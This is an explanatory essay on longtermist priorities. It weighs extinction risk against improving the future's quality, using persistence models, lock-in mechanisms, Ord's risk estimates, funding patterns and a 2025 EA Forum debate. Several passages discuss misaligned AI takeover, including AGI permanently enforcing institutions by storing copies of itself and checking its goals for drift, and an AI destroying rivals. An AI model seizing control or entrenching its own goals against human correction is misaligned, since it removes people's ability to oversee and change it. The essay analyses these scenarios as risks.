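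The same formula lets us compare survival with quality. Say each year of civilization is worth 1 if we survive and 0 if we do not. A reform that makes every year 5% better then has v = 0.05. Suppose r is one in a million for survival but one in a thousand for the reform. Securing survival is then worth a million years of civilization, and achieving the reform is worth 0.05 × 1,000 = 50 years, a ratio of 20,000. If the reform were as durable as survival, it would be worth 50,000 years and the ratio would fall to 20. In this example, survival's advantage comes mostly from how long the effect lasts rather than how much is at stake in a given year.

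The gap grows if humanity settles other stars. In Tarsney's second model, the number of settled stars rises with the cube of time, and for some values of r a tenfold reduction in r makes the attempt about ten thousand times as valuable. Changes that fade before most of the settlement happens would then have almost no effect on the total value.

But r covers more than reversal, because a lasting difference also needs what Tarsney calls "complement persistence", which matches Ord's condition that nobody would have made the same improvement later. For a reform, we therefore add the rates at which civilizations end, people repeal such reforms, and people would have adopted this one without our help. For survival, we add the rate at which civilizations end to the rate at which another civilization would have taken our place. Tarsney thinks we can safely assume that this replacement rate is no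 more than one in a million per year. On these assumptions, a reform can outlast the difference made by preventing extinction only if both repeal and independent adoption are extremely unlikely, and ordinary political reforms fall far short of that condition.

### Survival of civilization instead of maxipok

MacAskill and Assadi point out in *Beyond Existential Risk* that persistence skepticism, their term for the view that the effects of everything except extinction eventually fade, does not support maxipok. A persistence skeptic should expect even a global dictatorship to fade eventually, and so has no long-term reason to treat one as an existential catastrophe. The skeptic should instead follow a narrower principle that MacAskill and Assadi call Max-PS, which is to maximize the probability that human-originating civilization survives.

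The two principles differ most over AI, since an AI takeover need not end the civilization that humans started. MacAskill and Assadi conclude that Max-PS would not lead people to work on AI alignment, which aims to make AI systems pursue the goals we intend. Ord lists alignment as the highest priority in *The Precipice*, so this would be a large change in practice.

Other writers partly agree with this reading. Greaves and MacAskill also discuss AI takeover separately from extinction, because the AI might settle the stars and create an enormous population. Bostrom's broad use of "humanity" also fits it. Tarsney instead describes alignment research as work that might both raise the chance that our civilization survives the next thousand years and improve the lives of those in it. On that description, even a follower of Max-PS has some reason to support alignment, since an AI might, for instance,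 destroy its rivals and then fail to keep any civilization going.

To be consistent, a persistence skeptic who is not worried about AI takeover must also think that the effects of the AI's aims would fade, so that its civilization would eventually be about as good as ours would have been. This is much harder to believe than the claim that human dictatorships fall, because dictators die and their followers disagree, while an AI could copy its goals exactly.

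The skeptic could reply that only drastic changes last, because they remove the people who would otherwise reverse them. Nobody could restore human control after a takeover, whereas citizens could still amend a mediocre constitution. This reply would bring back something close to maxipok, but it fails if a government could make a mediocre constitution as hard to change as a takeover is to reverse.

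### How a civilization could get locked in

MacAskill and Assadi think that lock-in this century is at least as likely as extinction. They describe two mechanisms.

**Institutions that AI enforces.** An AGI might set up a system of government to serve its own aims, or people might design the system and use AGI to enforce it. MacAskill and Assadi draw on Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, who think that an AGI assigned to enforce a constitution could do so indefinitely. It could store exact copies of itself in many places and compare its current goals with its original ones to check for drift.

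This mechanism requires more than AGI. The designers must be able to give the AI the goals they want, which nobody yet knows how to do reliably. They need enough power, or wide enough agreement, that no rival can overthrow the system. The AI must also apply old rules to situations the designers never imagined, and preserving ambiguous rules exactly doesn't make them clearer. Finally, the people in charge must want permanence, and some may prefer to leave room for amendment.

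History gives only weak evidence about whether institutions could be permanent. Greaves and MacAskill mention the King's School in Canterbury, founded in 597, and a Texas school fund that dates from 1854. They calculate that if such funds failed at a rate of 2% a year, the Texas fund would have had only about a one in thirty chance of lasting this long. Some institutions do last for centuries, but 1,400 years is about a millionth of a billion years, and an institution can keep its name while its purposes change. The argument that institutions could be permanent depends on AI being very different from anything that has enforced rules before.

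**Claims to star systems.** Groups might divide up space once they can settle it, and the division might last if a group could defend a star system against a much stronger attacker. MacAskill and Assadi find such a defense plausible at technological maturity. Attackers would have to cross light years and hit precise targets at that range, while defenders could surround themselves with dust clouds or threaten to destroy the resources the attackers wanted.

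The most important assumption here is that defenders would have the advantage in a war between stars, which we have no experience of. They would need that advantage from early on, because one that appeared only at technological maturity would not protect the first claims. Even a secure border does not preserve the values of the people behind it. The descendants of the first settlers could change their minds, sell their territory or split into factions. Dividing up space can therefore fix how much each group controls, but fixing what each group does with its share seems to require the first mechanism as well.

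A change made now only has to last until lock-in, rather than for millions of years on its own. MacAskill and Assadi imagine a dictator who would normally hold power for ten years, but uses that time to find ways to hold it for twenty more, and then gets AGI and becomes impossible to remove.

Suppose that people repeal a reform with a probability of 1% a year. It lasts about a century on average, and if it makes each year 5% better, it is worth about five years of civilization. Now add a 10% chance that lock-in arrives in 30 years and keeps whatever laws are then in force for a million years. The reform has a 74% chance of lasting until then (0.99³⁰), so lock-in adds

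0.10 × 0.74 × 0.05 × 1,000,000 = 3,700 years.

If lock-in were 300 years away, the reform would have only a 5% chance of lasting, and the gain would be about 250 years. Both figures assume that nobody would have adopted the reform in the meantime without our help.

This is a strong reply to persistence skepticism, because a person can think that nearly all reforms fade and still find that a small chance of lock-in dominates the calculation. But its strength depends on the probability assigned to lock-in. Tarsney finds something similar when he allows for uncertainty about r. The expected value of long-term work rises a great deal, but on some plausible views it then depends on minuscule chances of enormous payoffs. A 10% chance of lock-in is not minuscule, but someone who puts the chance at one in a billion gets 0.000037 years instead of 3,700, and can ignore the possibility.

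### Whether survival lasts either

The skeptic's test also applies to survival. If we prevent extinction this century, humanity could still die out in the next. David Thorstad develops this point in *High risk, low reward*.

His simplest model gives every century the same value and the same risk of extinction. At the 20% risk of the earlier example, a civilization that survives this century can expect five centuries in all, so reducing this century's risk by a tenth, or two percentage points, is worth 0.02 × 5 = 0.1 centuries. At a 2% risk, it could expect 50 centuries, and reducing the risk by a tenth would again be worth 0.002 × 50 = 0.1 centuries. In this model, removing all of this century's risk is never worth more than one century, however high the risk is. Even cutting the risk by 90% in every century, from 20% to 2%, would add only 45 centuries.

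The result changes under the Time of Perils Hypothesis, which Thorstad models as N dangerous centuries with a 20% risk each, followed by safer ones. With N = 2 and a later risk of 0.1% per century, reducing this century's risk by a tenth is worth about 16 centuries. With N = 20 it is worth only 0.4 centuries, because humanity would probably die out in one of the other dangerous centuries. He compares this to a person with a 20% chance of dying each day, who should try very hard to survive if the danger will end after the weekend. If it will last all year, they will almost certainly die whatever they do today, and might do better to enjoy the time they have.

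This also lowers the value of lasting improvements, so it doesn't by itself favor putting quality first. The table uses Thorstad's assumptions and adds two improvements in quality. The figures are in centuries of civilization at its present value.

| Action | Risk stays at 20% | Risk is 20% for two centuries, then 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| Cut this century's risk by a tenth | 0.1 | 16 |
| Make every century 5% better for as long as civilization lasts | 0.2 | 32 |
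| Make only this century and the next 5% better | 0.07 | 0.07 |

The permanent improvement is worth twice as much as the cut in risk in both columns, because both actions raise the value of the whole future by a fixed proportion. Thorstad's argument therefore does not favour quality over survival when the improvement in quality lasts, but it does matter when the improvement fades. A temporary improvement is worth more than two thirds as much as the cut in risk if the risk stays high, but less than a two-hundredth as much if the risk soon falls.

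The claim that survival comes first because only extinction is permanent assumes a long future. People who think the risk of extinction is high today can expect such a future only if the danger soon passes, and Thorstad doubts that it will. He finds few details about how humanity becoming wiser would reduce the risk enough. A united world would care about everyone's safety instead of one nation's, but this would make the problem at most twenty times as important to the several countries that already have at least 5% of the world's population. He also doubts an economic argument that richer societies will spend enough on safety to drive the risk towards zero, partly because new technology can be dangerous even when it is developed for safety. Settling space would protect us from asteroids, but Ord puts the natural risk this century at only one in ten thousand, against one in six for all existential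 risk. People could carry an engineered disease to Mars. Colonies many light years apart would be safer, but we probably won't have them for millennia.

In a note, Thorstad sets aside the possibility that AI ends the danger by putting civilization under a single authority able to manage every risk. This may be the fastest way to a long and safe future. But an authority that could keep the risk of extinction very low for millions of years could probably also keep its laws and values in place for that long. Someone who relies on such an authority to explain why survival is so valuable cannot also claim that only extinction has permanent effects.

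### Lasting without being foreseeable

A change can last forever without anyone being able to predict whether it will do good. Tarsney separates two objections. One is that we could not make a lasting improvement even if we knew the chances of every result. The other is that lasting improvements are possible but we cannot tell which actions would bring them about. He finds the second much more plausible, since a person who knew all the chances could write a book of instructions for world leaders with enough correct predictions to convince them to follow it. Some institutions may settle into one of several stable forms, but we may not know which institutions these are until it is too late to influence them.

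Tarsney cites research in which forecasts by experts on politics and economics were sometimes little better than chance, and in which accuracy fell over longer time horizons. He knows of no data on forecasts made more than a century ahead.

Lock-in can make a change last, but it doesn't tell us whether the change will be good. Suppose that a permanent law on the rights of digital minds has a 60% chance of making the future 5% better and a 40% chance of making it 5% worse. Its expected effect is a gain of 1%. If the chances are even, the expected effect is zero, however long the law lasts. *Formalising the "washing out hypothesis"* (Webb 2021) models an altruist whose information about an action's effects gets noisier the further ahead they look. If the noise grows quickly enough, even an effect that seems to last forever has a finite expected value, and a short-term project may be better.

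However, the forum post *Possible misconceptions about strong longtermism* argues that we do not always have to predict the far future. If the world might enter a persistent state soon, we only have to predict what would cause that. This argument works well for extinction, because there is little more to forecast about a world without people. It works for a dictatorship if we are confident that it would be bad for as long as it lasted. It works less well for subtler choices, such as how to word a treaty on space, because we would have to know how each version would perform among people and machines very different from us.

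Greaves and MacAskill illustrate this difficulty with a longtermist in the Middle Ages, who would probably not have thought of speeding up the scientific revolution and might have backed spreading Christianity by force. They reply that we can act only on the possibilities we know of, with some allowance for those we don't, and that it would be too pessimistic to think AI safety work is as likely to backfire as to succeed. This is reasonable for work with a clear goal. The medieval example is more worrying for efforts to choose the values a civilization should keep, because people who spread Christianity by force were also confident that they were improving the world.

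Survival has an advantage here, but the case for it also depends on a forecast that the future would be good on average. In *The Washout Argument Against Longtermism*, Schwitzgebel (2023) argues that we cannot make such forecasts over a billion years or more, and that we cannot justifiably believe even that human extinction would be more likely to have bad consequences than good ones on that scale. If he is right, the far future gives us no reason to prefer survival to quality, or the reverse. His thesis does not cover nearer times, which may matter more than they seem to. In Tarsney's model of space settlement, if r is one in a hundred thousand per year, nearly all the expected value of preventing extinction arrives within the next one or two million years. But a million years is also far beyond anything we have ever forecast.

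Some ways of improving the quality of the long-term future need less foresight. Beckstead's case for broad strategies rested on the difficulty of predicting effects, and delaying lock-in is a more specific response to that difficulty. For example, people who want a space treaty to lapse unless countries renew it do not have to know which rules are best. They have to expect that those who decide later will know more than we do and will still want to choose well. They also have to get the clause into the treaty before the rules become permanent, and stop later governments from removing it.

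## Why longtermist work concentrated on extinction-level risks

Bostrom calls a risk existential if it threatens almost all future generations with death or with a permanent and drastic fall in their quality of life, so a permanent tyranny qualifies as well as extinction. His definition has included such outcomes short of extinction since 2002, when he gave some of them substantial probability. Yet in 2013 he observed that most discussion of existential risk had dealt only with human extinction, though he thought the other three classes of existential risk were about as serious.

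Since then, longtermists have given more attention to ruined futures, but mostly to those in which misaligned AI takes control. They have done much less work on other ruined futures, or on lasting changes too small to count as catastrophes.

### What researchers, advisers and funders chose

The best-known estimates of existential risk are Ord's, in *The Precipice*. He estimated the chance of an existential catastrophe over the next hundred years from each of several causes. He thought any of these figures could easily be three times too high or too low.

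| Cause | Ord's estimate for the next century |
|---|---|
| Stellar explosion | 1 in 1,000,000,000 |
| Asteroid or comet | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| Supervolcano | 1 in 10,000 |
| Natural pandemic | 1 in 10,000 |
| Nuclear war | 1 in 1,000 |
| Climate change | 1 in 1,000 |
| Other environmental damage | 1 in 1,000 |
| Engineered pandemic | 1 in 30 |
| Unaligned AI | 1 in 10 |
| Unforeseen human causes | 1 in 30 |
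| Other human causes | 1 in 50 |
| All causes | 1 in 6 |

Ord's table puts the risks from AI and engineered pandemics far above those from the other named causes. It has no separate row for a permanent dictatorship, although Ord discusses such futures in the book. It also has no row for a future in which people prosper but achieve only half of what they could have, because Ord would not call that an existential catastrophe.

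80,000 Hours, a non-profit that gives career advice, made similar choices. In the early 2020s it put AI and engineered pandemics at the top of its list of the world's most pressing problems, and also ranked nuclear war and conflict between great powers highly. It listed space governance, stable totalitarianism and the moral status of digital minds in a separate group of less developed problems.

Grants are harder to interpret. The main funder of this work is Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until November 2025. According to the encyclopedia article *Coefficient Giving*, it directed over $650 million in grants in 2024. Most of its money has come from Good Ventures, the foundation of Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, but Coefficient Giving (2025) reported directing more than $100 million from other donors in 2024 and more than twice that in part of 2025.

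InfluenceWatch, a website that profiles advocacy groups and their funders, counts 998 grants worth about $1.17 billion up to September 2020. By February 2026, Coefficient Giving and Good Ventures reported a total of over $4 billion. The difference averages more than $500 million a year.

The totals include global health and scientific research as well as catastrophic risks, so most of this was not longtermist spending in the narrow sense. For example, the $1 billion described in GiveWell's *Scaling Our Impact, With Support From a $1 Billion Commitment* (2026) apparently comes from Coefficient Giving, and GiveWell looks for cheap ways to save and improve lives now. The totals are therefore an upper limit on what the organisation has spent on survival.

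The organisation groups its longtermist grants under global catastrophic risks, with large programs on advanced AI and on pandemics. This category is broader than extinction, since a catastrophe can be global without killing everyone. But work to make a good future slightly better has no obvious place in it.

In his 2025 essays, MacAskill describes the prevailing approach as trying to avoid futures of roughly zero value by reducing the risk of human extinction or a takeover by misaligned AI. In Forethought's *Should we aim for flourishing over mere survival?*, he adds that even effective altruists and people close to them focus mostly on survival.

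### How much of this work concerns extinction

An AI takeover is an extinction-level risk because it could kill everyone, but it might not. A commenter on *Announcing*, the EA Forum post that introduced a 2025 debate about survival and quality, guessed that a takeover would lead to nearly all humans dying within a century about one time in three. Combined with Ord's 1 in 10 for AI, this guess gives about a 1 in 30 chance that AI takes over and nearly all humans die, the same as his figure for engineered pandemics. The chance that it takes over and many humans live on under its control is about 1 in 15. On these numbers, two thirds of the largest risk in Ord's table is the risk of a ruined future in which many people survive.

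Even the other third might not be extinction in Bostrom's sense, since his broad use of "humanity" could include the AI.

Longtermists have concentrated on preventing near-total losses of the future's value, especially losses that a single disaster would cause. Their concern has not been limited to extinction, since people who work on alignment are also trying to prevent futures that would be nearly worthless whether or not anyone survived. Longtermists have done much less about permanent dictatorship by humans or the careless treatment of digital minds, either of which could also ruin the future, and less still about making a good future much better.

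Some people doubt that reducing extinction risk and improving the long-term future are separate kinds of work. The forum user jackva argued that work to prevent existential risk, broadly understood, naturally makes extinction less likely and improves the futures in which we survive. Another commenter compared an AI takeover to a serious car crash, which could kill you or leave you with a much worse life. We should expect some overlap, but it is weaker for pandemics and space law. A stockpile of protective equipment does little to improve the values of the people it saves, and space law does little to prevent a pandemic.

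### The debate of March 2025

The EA Forum's *Existential Choices Debate Week* ran from March 17 to 23, 2025. Users marked on a scale how far they agreed that, "on the margin", people do more good by "reducing the chance of our extinction" than by "increasing the value of futures where we survive".

The organisers defined "on the margin" as where the next talented person or funder with no prior preference would achieve the most, so voters had to consider tractability. "Our" referred to intelligent life from Earth, including digital minds. The organisers did not count reducing extinction risk as a way of increasing the value of futures where we survive, because otherwise someone who thought that preventing extinction was the best way to improve the future would have had to vote neutral.

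The organisers chose the topic partly because people on the forum were talking about longtermism less than they used to. A movement whose priorities amount to preventing extinction can simply say so, but then nobody discusses projects that make sense only to people who care about the quality of the long-term future. The organisers had also noticed terms like "post-AGI governance" starting to appear.

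Many users explained their votes in the *Discussion Thread*. Based on the final positions shown beside comments, about 55 people leaned towards disagreeing with the statement and about 30 towards agreeing, so nearly two thirds leaned towards quality. Those who commented may differ from the others who voted.

The definition of "our extinction" makes even this result hard to interpret. Cotton-Barratt disagreed strongly with the statement, but he thought existential risk from AI deserved the most attention. He explained that most of this risk does not lead to extinction as the organisers defined it, so reducing it counts as work on the value of the future. He thought the risk of extinction for all intelligent life from Earth came mostly from future wars. Another participant found the definition so far from common sense that they ignored it and agreed fairly strongly with the statement. These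 two may not have disagreed much about what people should do.

MacAskill suggested separating the aims of ensuring that intelligent life from Earth has a future, improving futures that humans control, improving futures that AI controls, and making human control more likely. Cotton-Barratt proposed grouping the first and last aims together, against the middle two. This would have put most alignment work on the same side as preventing extinction, which is closer to how longtermists usually talk, but the forum kept the original statement.

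Several participants on the quality side doubted that the future would be good, often because of animals or digital minds. Others thought the complete extinction of intelligent life was very unlikely this century. Participants on the survival side most often cited tractability. One thought increasing the value of good futures was probably more important but much less tractable, and another called their own view of its tractability "unfortunately-dim".

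### Treating good futures as alike

MacAskill and Assadi think the usual focus on existential risk relies on an implicit belief in Dichotomy, which would let people treat all good futures as alike.

Some direct evidence supports this explanation. When Beckstead questioned the focus on existential risk in 2013, Bostrom defended the concept partly by suggesting that good civilizations might converge over time. But an implicit assumption is hard to confirm, because people who make it do not write it down, and others reach the same priorities without it. For example, one participant in the 2025 thread accepted that going from 0% to 1% of the possible value is worth no more than going from 98% to 99%, but still leaned towards survival, on the grounds that extinction is one of the very few things whose effects we can expect to last.

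As the valorium example showed, a belief in all-or-nothing futures can also lead to the opposite priority. A commenter on the debate announcement reasoned this way and suggested preventing small groups from using AI to seize power.

Dichotomy may therefore explain part of the concentration on extinction-level risks. It would justify that concentration only if it were true in a form that makes most futures in which humanity survives close to the best possible, and the case for that is weak.

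### Reaching safety before choosing a destination

Ord gives a different reason for putting survival first, one that does not require good futures to be alike. In *The Precipice*, he proposes that humanity proceed in three stages. The first is to reach existential security, where existential risk is low and stays low. The second is a Long Reflection, in which people work out what kind of future would be best and avoid irreversible steps until they have done so. The third is to achieve humanity's potential. This plan lets people leave the question of quality to successors who know more, in line with Bostrom's argument for keeping options open.

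This is a real justification, and we can say roughly when it holds. With MacAskill's figures of P = 0.80 and K = 0.10, a percentage point of K is worth 0.008 and a point of P is worth 0.001. If people in the Long Reflection would make 90% of our improvement to K anyway, acting now adds only 0.0008, slightly less than a point of P. If the two points take the same resources to gain, Ord's order is right when more than 87.5% of the work on quality can wait. If K is 0.50, the threshold falls to 37.5%.

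Ord's plan therefore depends on how much of the work can wait, and some of it cannot. The Long Reflection will not happen if one country uses AI to make its rule permanent, or if companies divide up the solar system and beyond before anyone has thought about how to share it. Someone who accepts the plan has a strong reason to prevent these outcomes now, even if they would not be existential catastrophes. One post that the debate's organisers recommended to participants proposes locking in "good reflective governance" in the hope that it would lead to the best futures.

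The plan gives less support to how most longtermists applied it. They worked on the first stage, existential security, and left the second, a period of reflection, mostly as an idea, although somebody has to prepare institutions for the reflection before it can begin. Starting that preparation early seems more important if the two stages might come close together. Advanced AI could bring both existential security and a permanent set of rules, possibly within a few years.

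### Causes that people can name and study

A research field is easier to start around an identifiable danger. Scientists can count craters to find out how often asteroids hit the Earth, and biologists can study how a virus spreads between people. Bostrom used such evidence in 2013 to argue that natural risks are extremely small over a century or so. Humanity has survived them for hundreds of thousands of years, and records of past impacts and models of supervolcanoes support the same conclusion.

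Trajectory changes are harder to study in this way. Genetic evidence shows that many Indian groups have rarely married their neighbours for several thousand years, and ancient texts describe a hierarchy of castes. The caste system has lasted, and it has done great harm to people at the bottom. To count it as a trajectory change, though, we also have to show that Indian society could easily have developed without it. Ancient Persia, Greece and Rome seem to have had similar but weaker systems that died out, which suggests that it could have. But something about the politics of ancient India may have made caste almost inevitable. Historians cannot test this, and forecasting the laws of a space-faring civilization would be harder still.

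This explains why the study of asteroids began. It explains much less about why AI came to dominate, because there are no past AI takeovers to count. Bostrom thought that most existential risk in the next century probably lay in speculative scenarios to which no rigorous method can assign precise probabilities. He also warned that even when an estimate is precise, the chance that the analysis is wrong may be larger than the estimated risk. Suppose scientists put the chance of a disaster at one in a billion, but there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that they have made a serious mistake and the true chance is one in a thousand. The overall risk is then about one in a million, a thousand times their estimate.

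If longtermists can work on AI takeover without reliable numbers, they can also work on permanent dictatorship without them, since both have recognisable causes and warning signs. Difficulty is a better reason for neglecting subtle differences among good futures, because it is hard to tell what would cause them or whether an effort to influence them had succeeded. Even then, that difficulty justifies starting with the easier problems only if solving the harder ones is not much more valuable.

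### Small fields and large ones

In 2002 Bostrom noted that a million dollars would vastly increase the amount of research on existential risk but would make almost no difference if spent on world peace. Hardly anyone studied existential risk at the time, so one more researcher could add a lot.

The small number of people working on existential risk was a good reason to prioritize it over established causes like peace, but not a reason to prioritize extinction risk over other long-term problems. Even fewer people were studying how to govern space settlement or treat digital minds, so the same argument would have supported work on those problems at least as strongly, provided that someone could make progress on them.

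The argument from neglectedness has also weakened for the risks that longtermists chose. MacAskill points out in Forethought's newsletter that AI safety and work on biological risks have received much more attention and investment in the last few years, making them relatively less neglected. Early disasters could bring in far more attention and investment.

Participants in the 2025 debate disagreed about whether improving the future is neglected. One argued that nearly every political movement tries to do it, including environmentalists, libertarians and the left. Another replied that these movements mostly assume the world will keep working as it has for the past 50 years. He thought far fewer people were considering how to manage a world where AGI is commonplace than how to build AGI.

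Neglect gives longtermists a reason to work on some parts of the future's quality, such as drafting laws on who would own an asteroid belt settled by machines, because very few other people do this work. It is only a weak reason to join general efforts to improve society, such as campaigns for better schools, because many people already work on them.

### Arguments that do not need the far future

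Longtermists also had to persuade other people, most of whom do not make decisions by thinking about the next billion years. In his 2022 essay *"Long-Termism" vs. "Existential Risk"*, the blogger Scott Alexander argued that longtermism and a thoughtful concern for people alive today rarely recommend different things in practice. If a catastrophe might kill you and everyone you know within a few decades, you don't need a philosophy of future generations to want to prevent it. He therefore thought it was often better to talk about existential risk directly.

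Neel Nanda, an AI safety researcher, made a similar case the same year in *Simplify EA Pitches to "Holy Shit, X-Risk"*. He argued that most of what longtermists recommend in practice is justified if AI has at least a 1% chance of causing an existential catastrophe within our lifetimes and engineered biology has at least a 0.1% chance. A listener who accepts these claims can skip the debate about population ethics and astronomical numbers.

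In a 2021 interview with 80,000 Hours, the researcher Carl Shulman based the common-sense case on what Americans' lives are worth in dollars, as Forethought later did. On one version of the calculation, the US government will spend $4 million to save an American's life, so the lives of 330 million Americans are worth about $1,320 trillion. If the chance that everyone dies this century is 1 in 6, then removing one hundredth of that risk is worth

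$1,320 trillion × 1/6 × 1/100 = $2.2 trillion.

The United States spends far less than this sum on preventing such catastrophes. The calculation treats Ord's 1 in 6 as the chance that everyone dies, although that figure also covers disasters that leave survivors. But even if only a third of the risk came from extinction, the sum would be over $700 billion.

These are good arguments for spending much more on preventing catastrophes. They also explain why a movement that wanted support would talk mostly about survival. But they don't justify putting survival ahead of quality for someone who already cares about the long-term future, because they were deliberately made without counting that future. Such a person might recruit the public to help prevent pandemics and also work on something the public will never care about.

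The arguments also apply to risks other than extinction. A commenter on the debate announcement called Alexander's essay extremely misleading because, in the commenter's view, it described his priorities as existential risk and then directed people towards extinction, while giving reasons that apply just as well to global disasters that leave survivors. A pandemic that killed 90% of us would also very probably kill you and most people you know. There is a similar common-sense case for preventing some ruined futures, such as a permanent dictatorship that began in ten years, because people alive today would have to live under it.

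One participant in the 2025 debate made a better argument about persuasion, that preventing extinction has a far broader coalition behind it than making the future large and wonderful. Longtermists need allies to get laws or treaties. This can justify a movement in choosing survival as its public cause, although its members may still work more quietly on the quality of the future. For the same reason, jackva objected to the debate itself, arguing that publicly weighing extinction against other goals makes effective altruists look out of touch to most people who are trying to do good, and loses them allies for the sake of arguments with limited practical use.

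### A funder's doubts about astronomical numbers

Funders had their own reasons to be careful with arguments about the far future. Holden Karnofsky co-founded GiveWell and led the project that became Coefficient Giving. In a 2014 blog post, *The Moral Value of the Far Future*, he discussed Bostrom's claim that the number of possible future lives dwarfs all other moral considerations. He saw no obvious flaw in it and gave it some weight. But it relied on specific predictions about a distant future, so he did not consider it "robust" and thought it would be irrational to let it play an overwhelming role in his actions.

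Karnofsky added that even if he fully accepted the argument, he would not know what followed from it. We know few specifics about the far future, and doing good now can also have large effects on later generations. Someone who values those generations a great deal might therefore end up doing the same things as someone who values them overwhelmingly.

A funder with these doubts can still support work against pandemics or dangerous AI, because such disasters would harm people alive today as well as future generations. It would find it much harder to support a project whose only benefit is a slightly better division of distant galaxies. Karnofsky's position helps explain how a large funder could spend money on catastrophic risks without accepting maxipok, and why it did not also fund projects that would benefit only the distant future.

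But his doubts count against the astronomical case for survival as well as the case for quality. Someone who shares them doesn't need to decide whether survival or quality matters more over the next billion years. They would concentrate on extinction risk because they care about the next few generations and estimate that the near-term risk is large, and a lower estimate would remove much of their reason to do so.

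### Little time before advanced AI

People who expect AGI soon often feel they have to focus entirely on surviving it. One participant in the 2025 debate put the chance of extinction in the next five years at more than 50% without further intervention, and believed that many who disagreed with the debate's statement would change their minds if they shared that estimate. In March 2025, 80,000 Hours announced that it would focus more on AGI because it thought AGI might arrive within a few years.

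A higher risk of catastrophe makes survival more valuable relative to quality, but at equal cost survival comes first only if P, the chance of survival, is below K, the expected quality of the future if we survive. If K is 0.10, improving quality is still worth more when the chance of catastrophe is 60%. MacAskill says his argument does not work for readers who think catastrophe is very likely, but with his own value for K, that means a chance of survival below about 10%.

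Short timelines may matter more because new fields take time to develop. If we have five years, this is a serious reason to prefer work researchers can already test on today's AI systems.

Yet if AI makes institutions permanent as soon as it arrives, the same deadline applies to improving them. Another participant in the debate had concluded from recent progress in language models that alignment would be easy and governance hard. They expected AI systems to follow instructions by default, and feared that governments or companies would use them to trap humanity in a dystopia. Someone who shares this forecast should respond to short timelines by working on who controls AI, which the debate's definitions count as improving the quality of the future.

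A short deadline can justify concentrating on whatever we can do in time. Whether that means working on survival depends on a forecast about alignment, and people who agree about the deadline can disagree about the forecast.

### Reluctance to choose for future people

Some longtermists avoid working on the quality of the future because they do not trust anyone, including themselves, to say what a good future would be. One participant in the thread was uncomfortable with shaping the future beyond making sure it exists. They reasoned that visions they would have accepted a century ago would probably seem bad to them now, while preventing extinction is at least acceptable on most moral views. Another preferred to leave the responsibility to wiser successors, and feared that trying to improve the future would lock in today's values.

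Work on the quality of the future can also become a contest. If utilitarians secure another 5% of the universe for their aims, other people lose 5%, whereas almost everyone gains from preventing a pandemic. One participant was afraid of teaching other communities to think competitively about the future, and thought some research on quality should stay private.

Some utopian movements of the 20th century did extraordinary harm, and MacAskill thinks this should make us especially wary of plans that aim at one narrow picture of the ideal future. This is one reason he prefers to aim at viatopia.

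This kind of caution is a good reason not to choose an ideal on behalf of future people, but it is not an objection to work that leaves the choice to them, such as preventing a permanent dictatorship.
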